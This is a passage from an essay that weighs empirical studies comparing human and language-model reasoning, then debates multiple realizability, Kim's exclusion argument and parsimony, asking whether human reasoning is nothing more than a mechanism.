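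People take longer over harder problems, and models that write a chain of thought write a longer one. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested whether the problems that take people longer also make models write more. The study used seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic and syllogisms to puzzles in which coloured grids change according to an unstated rule. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends largely on the hardware.

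*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, within each kind of problem, the correlation between the time people took and the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought averaged 0.57. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no such relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other can predict, which is about a third for 0.57. Across the seven kinds of problem the correlation was 0.97, which is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven pairs of averages. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the shortest chains of thought, while the grid puzzles took the most time and the longest chains.

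People's response times could correlate with how much a model writes simply because long questions take people more time to read and give the model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* checked for this in a test of reasoning from evidence to explanations. Question length did correlate with people's response times, at 0.67. But after the researchers removed its effect from both measures, response times still correlated with how much GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had written.

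Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious objection in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They varied the length of the same model's chains of thought, and in one condition removed them. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks from the original study. A person who had to answer a hard problem instantly would probably get it wrong, so thinking time seems to contribute to people's answers in a way that extra tokens often don't contribute to the model's. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models write more about harder problems simply because their training examples are longer for harder problems.

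Hu and Wang cite some evidence against that suspicion. In earlier work, researchers trained "student" models to copy a "teacher" model's chains of thought. The average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 in the teachers to 0.34 in the students. If the match came only from imitating long demonstrations, the students should have kept most of it.

In their own experiment, Hu and Wang changed a setting that controls how much effort two OpenAI models make, and the match with people stayed almost the same. This is weak evidence, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. It is more informative that they also compared easy sums with sums that were harder in a particular way, such as having a carry or a third number, written either in digits or in words. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were reliably slower with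 a carry when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model's chains of thought showed the same difference. Vankov and colleagues, however, found that this model wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit ones. Both findings can be right, because Hu and Wang counted the direction of each difference, however small.

A system that actually carries would show a carry effect, but so would a model that only writes out the school method, because describing a carry takes extra words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described a carry that it had not performed. The difference between digits and words is harder to explain as a result of writing out the method, so it is modest evidence of a deeper similarity.

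The response-time study is good evidence that many of the same problems take more effort for both people and models. It can't show whether they share a method or use different methods that both need more steps for harder problems. De Varda and colleagues do not claim that people and models follow the same steps. Hu and Wang report that De Varda's team, in reply to critics, placed the match at the "rational" level and not the algorithmic one, which means roughly that both put in effort where a problem requires it.

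### A model trained on human choices

Another approach is to train a network on human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. These contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In many experiments, people chose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, like a gambler trying slot machines. The resulting model, Centaur, had to predict each choice.

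Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had kept out of its training. They scored its predictions with the same penalty used to train language models, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models 0.56. A score of 0.44 means that a model typically gave a 64 per cent probability to the choice a participant made, and 0.56 corresponds to 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one. It also beat them when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, or added a third slot machine.

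The test most relevant to the identity argument was about logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. They used Centaur to predict people's responses to questions based on the American law school admission test. It did better than Llama, but the typical probability it assigned to people's responses was only about 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Llama.

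Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match people's choices, so its success on similar experiments is weak evidence that it uses the same process as people. Success on new kinds of experiment is better evidence, though it could also come from learning general patterns in how people choose.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues make a related complaint in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They value the collection of experiments but do not accept the model as a contribution to a unified theory of the mind. A psychologist might propose that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, a theory that explains many choices at once and could turn out to be false. Centaur predicts choices using 70 billion weights but does not provide a principle of this kind. Binz and colleagues could reply that they present the model as a guide to developing theories, and that a good predictor can help psychologists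 find what their existing theories miss. But Centaur would then be a tool for studying how people think, and its success would not yet explain how they do it.

Centaur also behaves unlike people on a digit-span test, in which a person hears a string of digits and repeats it. Most people manage about seven digits, but Vankov and colleagues report that Centaur repeated 256 perfectly. In a news report for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) describes critics who also objected to its superhuman reaction times. Binz and colleagues had run three simulations in which they fed Centaur its own earlier choices in place of a person's, and its behaviour resembled people's in all three. But Musslick (2025) considers Centaur's ability to generate behaviour, rather than predict it, largely untested.

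The digit-span result matters for reasoning as well as memory. People can hold only a few intermediate results in mind, so they write down long sums, draw diagrams and lose track of arguments with many conditions. A system that can repeat 256 digits doesn't have this limit and doesn't need the methods people use to get round it. This is much stronger evidence against a shared process than a small difference in prediction scores would be.

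### Everyday judgement across 258 experiments

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and gave them to 50 general-purpose models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The instructions and response options closely matched those that people had received. The experiments are about common-sense judgments, such as what another person wants, how objects will move, or how much someone is to blame for a bad outcome. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so a model can score well only by judging as people do.

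The measure was R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's answers account for. For comparison, Wu and colleagues randomly split the human participants into two groups and measured how well one group's answers matched the other's, correcting for the groups' smaller size.

| Experiments using | Best model's match with people | People's match with other people |
|---|---|---|
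| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants to check whether noisy data or mistakes in converting the experiments had caused part of the gap. The new participants' answers matched the original ones at 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap also doesn't seem to come from models being better than people. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

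Larger models matched people better, but among models with public weights, newer ones were not consistently closer to people than older ones of the same size. Over the same two years, models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming rose much faster than their similarity to people. The achievements that impress people who make the identity argument are therefore a poor guide to how human-like a model's judgement is.

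By Guest and Martin's reasoning, a mismatch should count against a shared process once researchers have excluded other causes, but here they can't exclude all of them. Two people who reason in the same way can still disagree if they know different things, and a model trained mostly on text has little information about how objects move. Gemini's answers matched people's least well on physical problems, which fits this explanation. The data also include only the answers, not how long they took. The results make it hard to maintain that models already reproduce ordinary human judgement, but they are less direct evidence about how people and models reach their judgements.

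Written questions may also miss how people reason when they have to act. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe a study of a moral dilemma in which pushing one person off a footbridge would save five others. When they read about the dilemma, only 10 per cent of participants said they would push, but 65 per cent did so in virtual reality. A model that matched the written answers perfectly would still predict poorly what the same people do.

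### Believable conclusions

If all fish can swim and salmon can swim, it doesn't follow that salmon are fish, since ducks can swim too. Many people will say it does follow, because the conclusion is true. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect. In one experiment in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people judging the logic were 20 percentage points less accurate when logic and belief conflicted than when they agreed.

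Early language models made mistakes similar to people's. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave models several reasoning tests, including the Wason selection task, in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. In the task's usual form, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Checking the rule requires turning over the vowel and the odd number, but many people choose the vowel and the even number. People do better when the rule is about something familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking, and so did the models Chinchilla, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5. Millière and Buckner add that models in this study were less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer.

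Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) observed the start of this change when they gave models 150 trick questions. For example, if a colony doubles in size every day, on which day is it half as big as on day 60? The answer is day 59, but day 30 is tempting. The earliest and smallest models often gave odd replies, such as "a lot". Later ones gave the tempting answer, as people do, but this pattern disappeared with ChatGPT.

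A 2026 comparison, *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave a modified Wason task to people and current models. In English, people got 19 per cent right, ChatGPT 85 per cent, Claude 98 per cent and Gemini 100 per cent. The results in Hebrew were similar. In Russian, ChatGPT got 45 per cent, slightly less than people tested in that language, while the other two models made no mistakes. These accuracy figures do not compare believable with unbelievable material, so they don't prove that content effects have vanished, although a model that gets everything right cannot show one on that task.

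The evidence is mixed on whether language models reason about cause and effect as people do. A pupil might be late because of a delayed bus or a forgotten alarm clock. Learning that the bus was delayed makes the alarm clock a less likely cause, but people tend to lower their estimate of its likelihood too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most models do not show this bias and apply rules more strictly than people, who seem to allow for causes that nobody has mentioned. But Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and models made similar errors on everyday causal problems. Whether current models share human errors evidently depends a good deal on the task.

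Earlier models made human mistakes in reasoning, many of which later models no longer make. This is a difficulty for the claim that networks reason by the same process as people. If the earlier models made those mistakes because they reasoned as people do, it is unclear how the later models reason. A defender of the claim might reply that a course in logic also teaches people to avoid some errors without giving them a different kind of mind. That is fair, but if a shared process is equally compatible with the errors and with their absence, neither is evidence for it.

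Research on the inner workings of models supports the claim better. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works the same way whatever the subject matter. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this circuit, particularly when the valid conclusion is hard to believe. *When fast logic meets slow belief* argues that something similar happens in people, with logic and belief processed in parallel. At this coarse level, people and models may well produce content effects in the same way. The case would be much stronger if they also matched in finer details, such as which kinds of syllogism are most prone to having belief override logic.

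### How people and networks learn

Millière and Buckner point out that language models learn from orders of magnitude more language than people do, and from text and code, whereas children learn from speech. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would hear 73 million in ten years. A model trained on a trillion words has had more than 13,000 times as many. The child has also spent those years looking at things, handling them and watching what happens.

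This is a clear difference in how people and networks learn, but the same-process claim is about how they reason once they have learned. One pupil may need ten examples to master long division and another a thousand, and both may end up dividing in the same way. Still, a gap of this size makes it less likely that people and networks end up with the same methods, because a learner that needs so much more text probably picks up different regularities from it. A defender of the claim could answer that evolution did part of the child's learning in advance. If so, people start with some structure that the network must acquire from text or do without, and we don't yet know whether what it acquires is the same.

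People also keep learning, while a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. A model can pick up a new rule from its input text and apply it at once, but the rule is lost when that text is gone, unless the software around the model has saved a note. A person who solves a puzzle on Monday will usually find it easier on Tuesday, because the effort has changed the brain.

The difference in lasting learning matters less than the others, because people can also reason without it. Some people with amnesia cannot form lasting new memories but can still follow an argument and draw a conclusion from it. Lasting learning does affect which methods a person builds up over the years, so it may matter more for a mathematician's decade of work on one problem than for a single inference.

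### Reasoning without the language network

Barenholtz suggests that people produce speech, and perhaps thought, by continuing a sequence of words. Researchers can test the part about thought with brain imaging. They first find a person's language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads made-up words. They then observe the same areas while the person does something else.

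Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed research on language and thought in the brain in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). The brain's language network responds strongly when people understand or produce sentences, but it is largely inactive when they do sums, solve logic problems or work out what somebody else believes. Those tasks rely mainly on other brain areas.

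A quiet brain area might still contribute something that a scanner doesn't pick up, so evidence from brain damage is important. Some people with severe aphasia have lost nearly all their ability to speak and to understand speech, usually after a stroke. Several of them could still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. Language may have helped them acquire these abilities before the damage, but they evidently don't need it to use them.

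This is strong evidence against the idea that human reasoning consists of producing the next word, even silently. But people and networks could still share a process if the brain areas that do the reasoning work by predicting something other than words. That proposal needs its own evidence, because the success of language models at continuing text doesn't show that anything similar happens in parts of the brain that don't handle text.

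The models may not reason in words either. De Varda told MIT News that their chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. He infers that the real computation probably takes place in an abstract, non-linguistic form, and compares this to human thought. If he is right, it is too simple to contrast machines that think in words with people who don't. But two systems that both reason without words can still have little else in common.

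### Differences of material and differences of method

Defenders of the same-process claim can reply that some of these differences are only in material, so people and networks could still compute the same thing, even with the same algorithm. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the habit of denying that a model is really competent because its strategy differs from ours. The warning is fair, but it supports only the claim that networks reason, which could be true even if people reason differently.

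Some differences between people and networks may concern only the material they are made of, while others are at least partly about the algorithm. The location of reasoning in the brain could be only a material difference, because the same algorithm might run in one area or in several. Whether the steps of reasoning operate on words is a question about the algorithm. The limit on human memory is also at least partly about the algorithm, because a person who can keep only a few things in mind has to break a problem up differently from a system that can look back over thousands of words at once.

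The work on syllogisms suggests that people and networks use similar algorithms, but only in outline. Both seem to combine learned associations with more general rules, and the associations sometimes conflict with the rules. This similarity may be important, but many quite different mechanisms would fit the description.

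## Whether being carried out by a mechanism means being nothing more than it

Suppose that the same-process claim is right after all, and that a mechanism much like a neural network carries out human reasoning. The identity argument concludes that human reasoning is *nothing more than* that mechanism. People use these words for at least three different claims:

- No extra ingredient: when a person reasons, nothing is at work except the mechanism. No soul, for example, steps in to supply the conclusion.
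- Identity of kinds: reasoning is this kind of mechanism, as water is H₂O, so anything that reasons must contain one.
- Complete description: someone who knew every part and step of the mechanism would know everything worth knowing about the reasoning.

A pocket calculator shows that the absence of an extra ingredient doesn't establish the other two claims. When someone enters 27 + 15, the calculator displays 42, and it contains only ordinary electronic parts. Yet addition is not a kind of circuit, because an adding machine made of gears also adds. A full record of the voltages would explain why the display shows 42, but it would leave out what the calculator has in common with the gears and the fact that 42 is the right answer. A faulty calculator that failed to carry the 1 and displayed 32 would follow the same laws of physics as a working one. To call 32 a mistake, one has to know that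 the machine is supposed to add.

A clever enough engineer could work out from the voltages that the machine adds, and someone who thinks the physical description is complete could raise this as an objection. But the engineer would then have two descriptions, and would need the one about addition to say what the gears and the circuits have in common.

Reasoning might still turn out to differ from addition in this respect. But the absence of a soul is not enough to show that reasoning is identical with a mechanism, or that a description of the mechanism leaves nothing out.

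### Brain states, octopuses and money

Around 1960 philosophers such as J. J. C. Smart and Herbert Feigl defended type identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. The theory's most influential critic was Hilary Putnam, but he began his 1967 paper *The Nature of Mental States* by defending it against a weak objection. People can know that they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains, and some philosophers took this to show that pain is not a brain state. Putnam answered that people can also know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, yet temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. Similarly, people reasoned for thousands of years before anyone had heard of neurons, but this doesn't show that reasoning is anything other than the activity of neurons.

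Putnam's own objection was that the theory requires too much physical similarity between species. If pain is a certain physical and chemical state, every creature in pain must be in that state, and no creature can be in it without being in pain. This has to hold for mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any life on other planets. Putnam thought this was possible, since octopuses and mammals have evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cell. But the theory is about *every* psychological state, so a single exception would refute it, and he thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was one. Hunger, for example, might have one physical basis in an octopus and another in a mammal.

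Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. Functionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is the view that what makes something a thought or a pain is the role it plays in a system, not what it consists of. Putnam described such roles with a table that lists, for every combination of state and input, the probability of each next state and output. A turnstile has a simple table. If it is locked, a coin unlocks it, and if it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. "Locked" is whatever state plays that part, whether it involves a steel bolt or a magnet. On this view, many different materials could likewise fill the roles in the far larger table for a mind, so minds are multiply realizable.

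Functionalism doesn't rule out an extra ingredient. Putnam remarked that a body together with a soul, if souls exist, could fit such a table.

In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor made a similar argument using Gresham's law, the rule in economics that bad money drives out good. If shops must accept worn coins and full-weight coins at the same value, people spend the worn ones and hoard the others. Fodor was willing to believe that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But exchanges can involve strings of shells, dollar bills, or signing a cheque, and it is hard to see what physical property they could all share.

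Fodor set out what it would take to reduce such a law to physics. Suppose the law is that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. A reduction requires three further laws:

- S₁ ↔ P₁
- S₂ ↔ P₂
- P₁ → P₂

P₁ and P₂ are kinds that physics recognises, and the first two laws connect one science to another. For Gresham's law, P₁ would have to fit every possible monetary system. Fodor thought that even a match with the systems that actually exist would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

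Fodor distinguished token physicalism from type physicalism. Token physicalism holds that every particular event is a physical event, while type physicalism holds that every kind a science mentions is a physical kind. A particular payment with a five-dollar bill is a physical event, but payment is not a physical kind. Token physicalism is close to the claim that reasoning has no ingredient beyond the mechanism that carries it out, and type physicalism is close to the claim that reasoning and that mechanism are the same kind. Fodor thought that many psychologists tried to reduce psychology to neurology only because they had confused the two views.

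### Success in a second material

Fodor thought it increasingly likely that the laws of nature allow automata that fit psychological descriptions without fitting any neurological ones. Neural networks may be the first good examples. The identity argument's third step is that a network running on silicon chips reasons. But if it does, reasoning is neither a kind of brain activity, since the network has no brain, nor a kind of activity in silicon, since people don't think with chips. So the more convincing a network's success is, the weaker the case for identifying reasoning with activity in either material.

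A defender can answer that the mechanism is the computation, which we are supposing people and networks share, rather than the silicon. This is a much better version of the claim, but it can face the same problem, because different computations can do the same task. Adding in columns and counting on are both addition, and the Clock and the Pizza are both ways for a network to add. A conventional computer program can also draw valid conclusions by applying written rules of logic to written premises, without anything like a neural network. If that is reasoning, then reasoning is not identical with the network's kind of computation. The defender may deny that the conventional program reasons, but this is awkward if they counted the network as a reasoner because of its results.

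The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1992) suggested a more modest position in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*. Even if no single physical state goes with pain in every creature, one state may go with it in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. We could then identify human pain with the state that goes with it in humans. This suits the identity argument quite well, since its conclusion is only about human reasoning.

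However, anyone who accepts such restricted identities must give up the belief that pain is a single natural kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out. Kim was prepared to accept drastic consequences like this. He concluded that multiple realizability would leave psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a conclusion McClamrock quotes and rejects in *Emergence Unscathed*.

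This problem is especially serious for the identity argument, which uses networks to draw conclusions about people. If human reasoning and network reasoning are separate kinds with the same name, analyzing a network shows only what network reasoning is. To keep the connection, a defender has to say that the two are one kind because they share a pattern of computation. But then the pattern makes something reasoning, whatever carries it out, which is very close to Putnam's functionalism.

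### Why implementation is not always "mere"

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) argue that mechanisms can teach us about reasoning even if reasoning is not identical with any particular mechanism. They distinguish independence in what exists from independence in method. Psychology is independent in what exists if its kinds, such as beliefs and memories, are not identical with kinds of brain state. It is independent in method if psychologists can and must study the mind without studying what carries it out. McGrath and Russin hold that multiple realizability supports independence in what exists but does not imply independence in method.

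They explain this with chess. People can play with carved pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand, so a pawn cannot be defined by its shape. Someone who knows the rules and wants to learn strategy can ignore what the pawns are made of. But an observer who has to work out the rules by watching can learn a great deal from the pieces. If those in the front row are all the same size and shape, they probably all move in the same way. This clue is useful when the set is carved, even though coconuts might not provide it. Psychologists are in the observer's position, because nobody has given them the rules of human thought.

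McGrath and Russin direct this argument against an old reason for ignoring neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, which is easy to understand if a thought has parts that the mind can rearrange. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the networks of the time either lacked such structure, and so could not explain thought, or were at best one way of building a symbol system. They did not object to networks as theories of how the brain implements symbols, but they did not think such theories would change psychology. They observed that people who model molecules do not claim to have a new theory of geology that makes rocks and rivers unnecessary.

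Their most useful example for the identity argument is the VAX, a computer of the period. Its circuits form a network of elements that switch when enough excitation reaches them, roughly as a brain's do. But the VAX ran ordinary programs that stored and retrieved symbols, and nobody could have learned how those programs worked just from knowing that excitation spreads through the circuits. Similarly, the fact that neurons form a network doesn't show that reasoning consists of one idea exciting another.

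McGrath and Russin accept part of this. The objection is a good one against enthusiasts for networks who wanted to discard the older theories altogether. If a network succeeds because it implements the constructs those theories describe, such as the sentence structures of traditional linguistics, then its success confirms those theories. Something similar may be true of logic. The circuit for syllogisms that researchers have found in language models works the same way whatever the subject, as a general rule of inference would. If that finding holds up, it is evidence that rules of inference can be real parts of a working reasoner, not that networks have made them obsolete.

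But McGrath and Russin reject the conclusion that psychologists can learn nothing from networks. They accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of switching between two senses of "implementation". In the strict sense, someone specifies every rule in advance and the machine follows them, as a chess program follows the rules of chess. Studying such a machine teaches us nothing new about the rules. In the looser sense common in psychology, researchers have only a vague idea of a capacity, and a network that implements it may fill in the details in unexpected ways. It might show, for instance, whether a system needs some built-in structure to combine ideas or can learn to do so from data alone. On this account, Fodor and Pylyshyn count networks as implementations in the loose sense, then dismiss them as if they were implementations in the strict sense.

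McGrath and Russin mention a theorem that gives their case less support than it seems to. It says that networks with several layers can approximate any function, including one that a theory of symbols specifies. This guarantees only that the outputs can match, not that the network contains anything like the theory's symbols. Their case therefore depends on research into the inner workings of networks, which they describe as promising. They leave it to future research to establish that a particular network is a second realization of a human capacity.

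The same distinction counts against a well-known attack on multiple realizability. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology. Since it is plainly relevant, they concluded that mental states are not multiply realized. McGrath and Russin reply that neuroscience can be relevant even if mental states are multiply realized, just as the shape of the pawns can be. Bechtel and Mundale also suggested that different species share brain states if we classify those states partly by what they do. McGrath and Russin answer that stretching "brain state" to include artificial networks would mean classifying by function alone, and "brain states" defined that way would be multiply realizable too.

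McGrath and Russin end with a possibility more favourable to the idea of complete description. The computer scientist Richard Sutton draws a "bitter lesson" from the history of AI, which is that researchers made progress by building larger systems that found their own solutions rather than by building in their theories of how people think. Perhaps real reasoning is also too complicated for any tidy theory, and only a description of the mechanism could be accurate. McGrath and Russin regard this as speculative. They note that reproducing a capacity is different from explaining it, and that a simplified theory may be valuable because people can understand it. A full list of a network's billions of weights would be accurate, but nobody could learn from it why the network got a syllogism wrong.

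### What a system learned from and what it is doing

People who call a model "just a next-token predictor" mistake what it was trained to do for what it computes and can do. In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander calls this a confusion of levels and argues that people have the same levels as models.

| | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | A company in search of profit |
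| What most of the learning consists of | Predicting what the senses will deliver next | Predicting the next token |
| An example of the computation inside | Brain cells that track location with doughnut-shaped patterns of activity | Spiral curves that track the position in a line of text |
| An example of what it does, in ordinary terms | Finding the way home | Working out where a line should end |

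The spiral curves come from research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare that with the usual line length. According to Alexander, who warns that his grasp of the details is shaky, a separate feature for each possible count would take about a hundred features, which is a lot for such a small job. A single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise. The model instead represents the count as a point on a spiral in six dimensions, and compares two such numbers by, in effect, rotating the curves. Training on prediction explains why the model has this machinery, but nobody could have predicted the spirals from the training objective.

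Alexander gives a similar account of how people learn arithmetic. A child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult adding up a bill is not predicting a teacher. He also mentions monks, who choose celibacy with brains that evolution shaped for reproduction.

The comparison of people with models relies partly on the theory that brains learn by prediction, which could be wrong. The warning about levels doesn't depend on that theory. The comparison also doesn't support the claim that people and models reason by the same process. Alexander expects their algorithms to differ, and accepts that some of the differences may be important.

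The rows of the table also differ in whether they describe the past or the present, which matters for the identity argument. Evolution and training are facts about a system's past, so they don't compete with the statement that it is now adding. But "these neurons are firing" and "she is adding 27 and 15" are both about the present, and both seem to explain why she writes 42. There is a serious argument that only one can be the real cause.

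### Kim's exclusion argument

Someone who concludes that the last train has gone picks up a phone to call a taxi. The conclusion seems to be what makes the hand move. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, argues that this cannot be so if the belief depends on the brain but is not identical with anything in it. A slightly simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. The belief depends wholly on a state of the brain, but is distinct from it.
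2. If a physical event, such as the movement of a hand, has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. Here that cause is the brain state.
3. An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim at once and either would have killed.
4. Actions are not like that. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if two independent causes produced every movement anyone made.
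5. So the belief does not cause the hand to move.

This argument is the most serious challenge to the position Putnam and Fodor made popular, that reasoning requires nothing beyond its mechanism but is not identical with it. Kim says that reasoning involves "the causation of new belief by old belief", so if beliefs cause nothing, nobody ever reaches a conclusion because of the premises. The argument doesn't simply assume that everything is physical. Its second step allows souls to exist, as long as they don't interfere with physical events, and the principle in its third step doesn't mention minds.

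Many philosophers reply that the argument proves too much. *Mental Causation* explains that it threatens any property that different physical arrangements can realize, including those that biologists and geologists study. If the argument were sound, a shortage of money could not cause a shop to close, because the particles involved would already have caused the closure. Fodor and others take this as a sign that the argument contains a mistake. Kim's supporters answer that we still need to explain how a belief or a shortage can be a cause. That is a fair request, but lacking this explanation is a much smaller problem than facing a proof that beliefs cause nothing.

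Another reply is that the belief and the brain state explain different things. If the neurons had fired slightly differently, the hand might have moved along a slightly different path, but the person would still have called a taxi. Perhaps the brain state explains the exact path, and the belief explains why the movement was a call. But if the brain state produced that exact movement in those surroundings, it seems to have produced the call as well.

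A more promising reply denies that the two causes compete. In an example from *Mental Causation*, Gus steps on Lilian's toe, and both Gus and his foot cause her pain. Nobody thinks that the foot's role rules out his, or that the pain has two independent causes. Some philosophers hold that a belief's causal powers are likewise part of the powers of the brain state that realizes it. In a review also called *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, Melnyk argues that a mental state can be a cause if it is realized in the right way, even if it is not identical to the physical state that realizes it, and that Kim's exclusion principle seems to be false. But this reply must explain exactly how the belief is related to the brain state, because otherwise "part of" may only name whatever relation would solve the problem.

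Other philosophers start from interventionism, a theory of causation on which one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. The belief looks like a cause by this test, because if a friend changes it by mentioning a later train, the phone stays in the pocket. But the remark also changes the brain, and nobody can change the belief while leaving the brain exactly as it was. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a vigorous debate about whether interventionists are entitled to reject Kim's principle.

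The simplest way to escape the exclusion argument is to deny its first step and say that the belief is the brain state, at least in human beings. Since the brain state causes the call, so does the belief. This reply accepts reduction, so the exclusion argument may well help the identity argument reach its conclusion, provided that independent evidence shows which brain process the reasoning is. But the exclusion argument doesn't support people who use "nothing more than a mechanism" to mean that reasoning never really makes a difference, because a belief that is a brain state has all of that state's effects.

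Even if reasoning is identical to the mechanism that carries it out, a description of the mechanism would not be a complete description of the reasoning. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that "mental" and "physical" are two ways of describing the same events. On his view, an event has the same effects whichever way we describe it, just as it would whether we described it in English or in German. When someone hails a taxi to catch a train, a neurologist could trace every signal from the eye to the hand without mentioning the train, but someone who read only that account would not know why the person wanted a taxi.

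## Whether a second explanation makes the original capacity unnecessary

The dispensability argument might survive even if people and networks reason quite differently, because it relies on parsimony, the principle that we should not believe in things the evidence doesn't require, and not on any similarity between them. When nobody knew how a mechanism could write a proof, it was reasonable to suppose that the proofs people write came from something more than a mechanism. Networks now write proofs too, so that reason for believing in something more seems to be gone.

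The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a similar argument about mental states in general. In a 1960 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked: "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" But he then asked whether this would get rid of mental states or only explain what they are, and suggested that there was no interesting difference.

If the capacity to reason is something the brain's mechanism does, the dispensability argument's appeal to parsimony gives no reason to reject it. Parsimony counts only against a capacity distinct from any such mechanism, like the immaterial soul Menuge believes in. To reject the ordinary ability to draw conclusions, one would also have to show that nothing in the brain counts as that ability.

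### Losing support and being refuted

The success of neural networks takes away the grounds for believing in a distinct capacity of reason, but it isn't evidence that there is no such capacity. In philosophers' terms, it undercuts the belief without rebutting it. If someone suspects a burglar because of a noise in the garden, learning that a fox made the noise undercuts the suspicion, whereas a recording from a camera that covered the whole garden and shows nobody there rebuts it.

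Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that, before considering how people behave, someone gives a probability of 0.5 to a distinct capacity. Suppose also that reasoning-like behaviour has a probability of 0.9 if people have the capacity and, as things looked before neural networks, only 0.01 if they don't. The behaviour then raises the probability of the capacity to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

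Then networks arrive, and the behaviour no longer seems so surprising without the capacity. If the second figure goes up from 0.01 to 0.5, the result is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

The person believed in the capacity with near-certainty, but now considers it only a little more likely than not. They still have slightly more reason to believe in it than they did before considering the behaviour. Even if the behaviour were certain to occur without the capacity, their belief would fall only to 0.47, just below where it began.

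The starting probability matters a great deal, and parsimony can lower it. Someone who thinks extra entities are improbable might start at 0.1 instead of 0.5.

| Probability of the behaviour without the capacity | Belief in the capacity, starting from 0.5 | Belief in the capacity, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

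Someone who starts at 0.1 can go from confident belief to confident disbelief after seeing the networks. This is the strongest form of the dispensability argument, and it is a respectable way to reason. But the disbelief comes from the low starting point, which the person had before seeing any network. Someone who started at 0.5 could reasonably keep believing after seeing the same networks.

Parsimony also doesn't count against everything we can't observe. Gilestro points out that it doesn't count against electrons and genes, because they have consequences beyond the facts scientists introduced them to explain. If a distinct capacity of reason had other consequences, networks would have to account for those too.

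### Evidence other than behaviour

The dispensability argument depends on the assumption that behaviour was the only evidence for a capacity to reason, but people also seem to have evidence from their own case. When someone works out that the last train has gone, the conclusion seems to them to follow from their thought about the time, and they don't just hear themselves say it.

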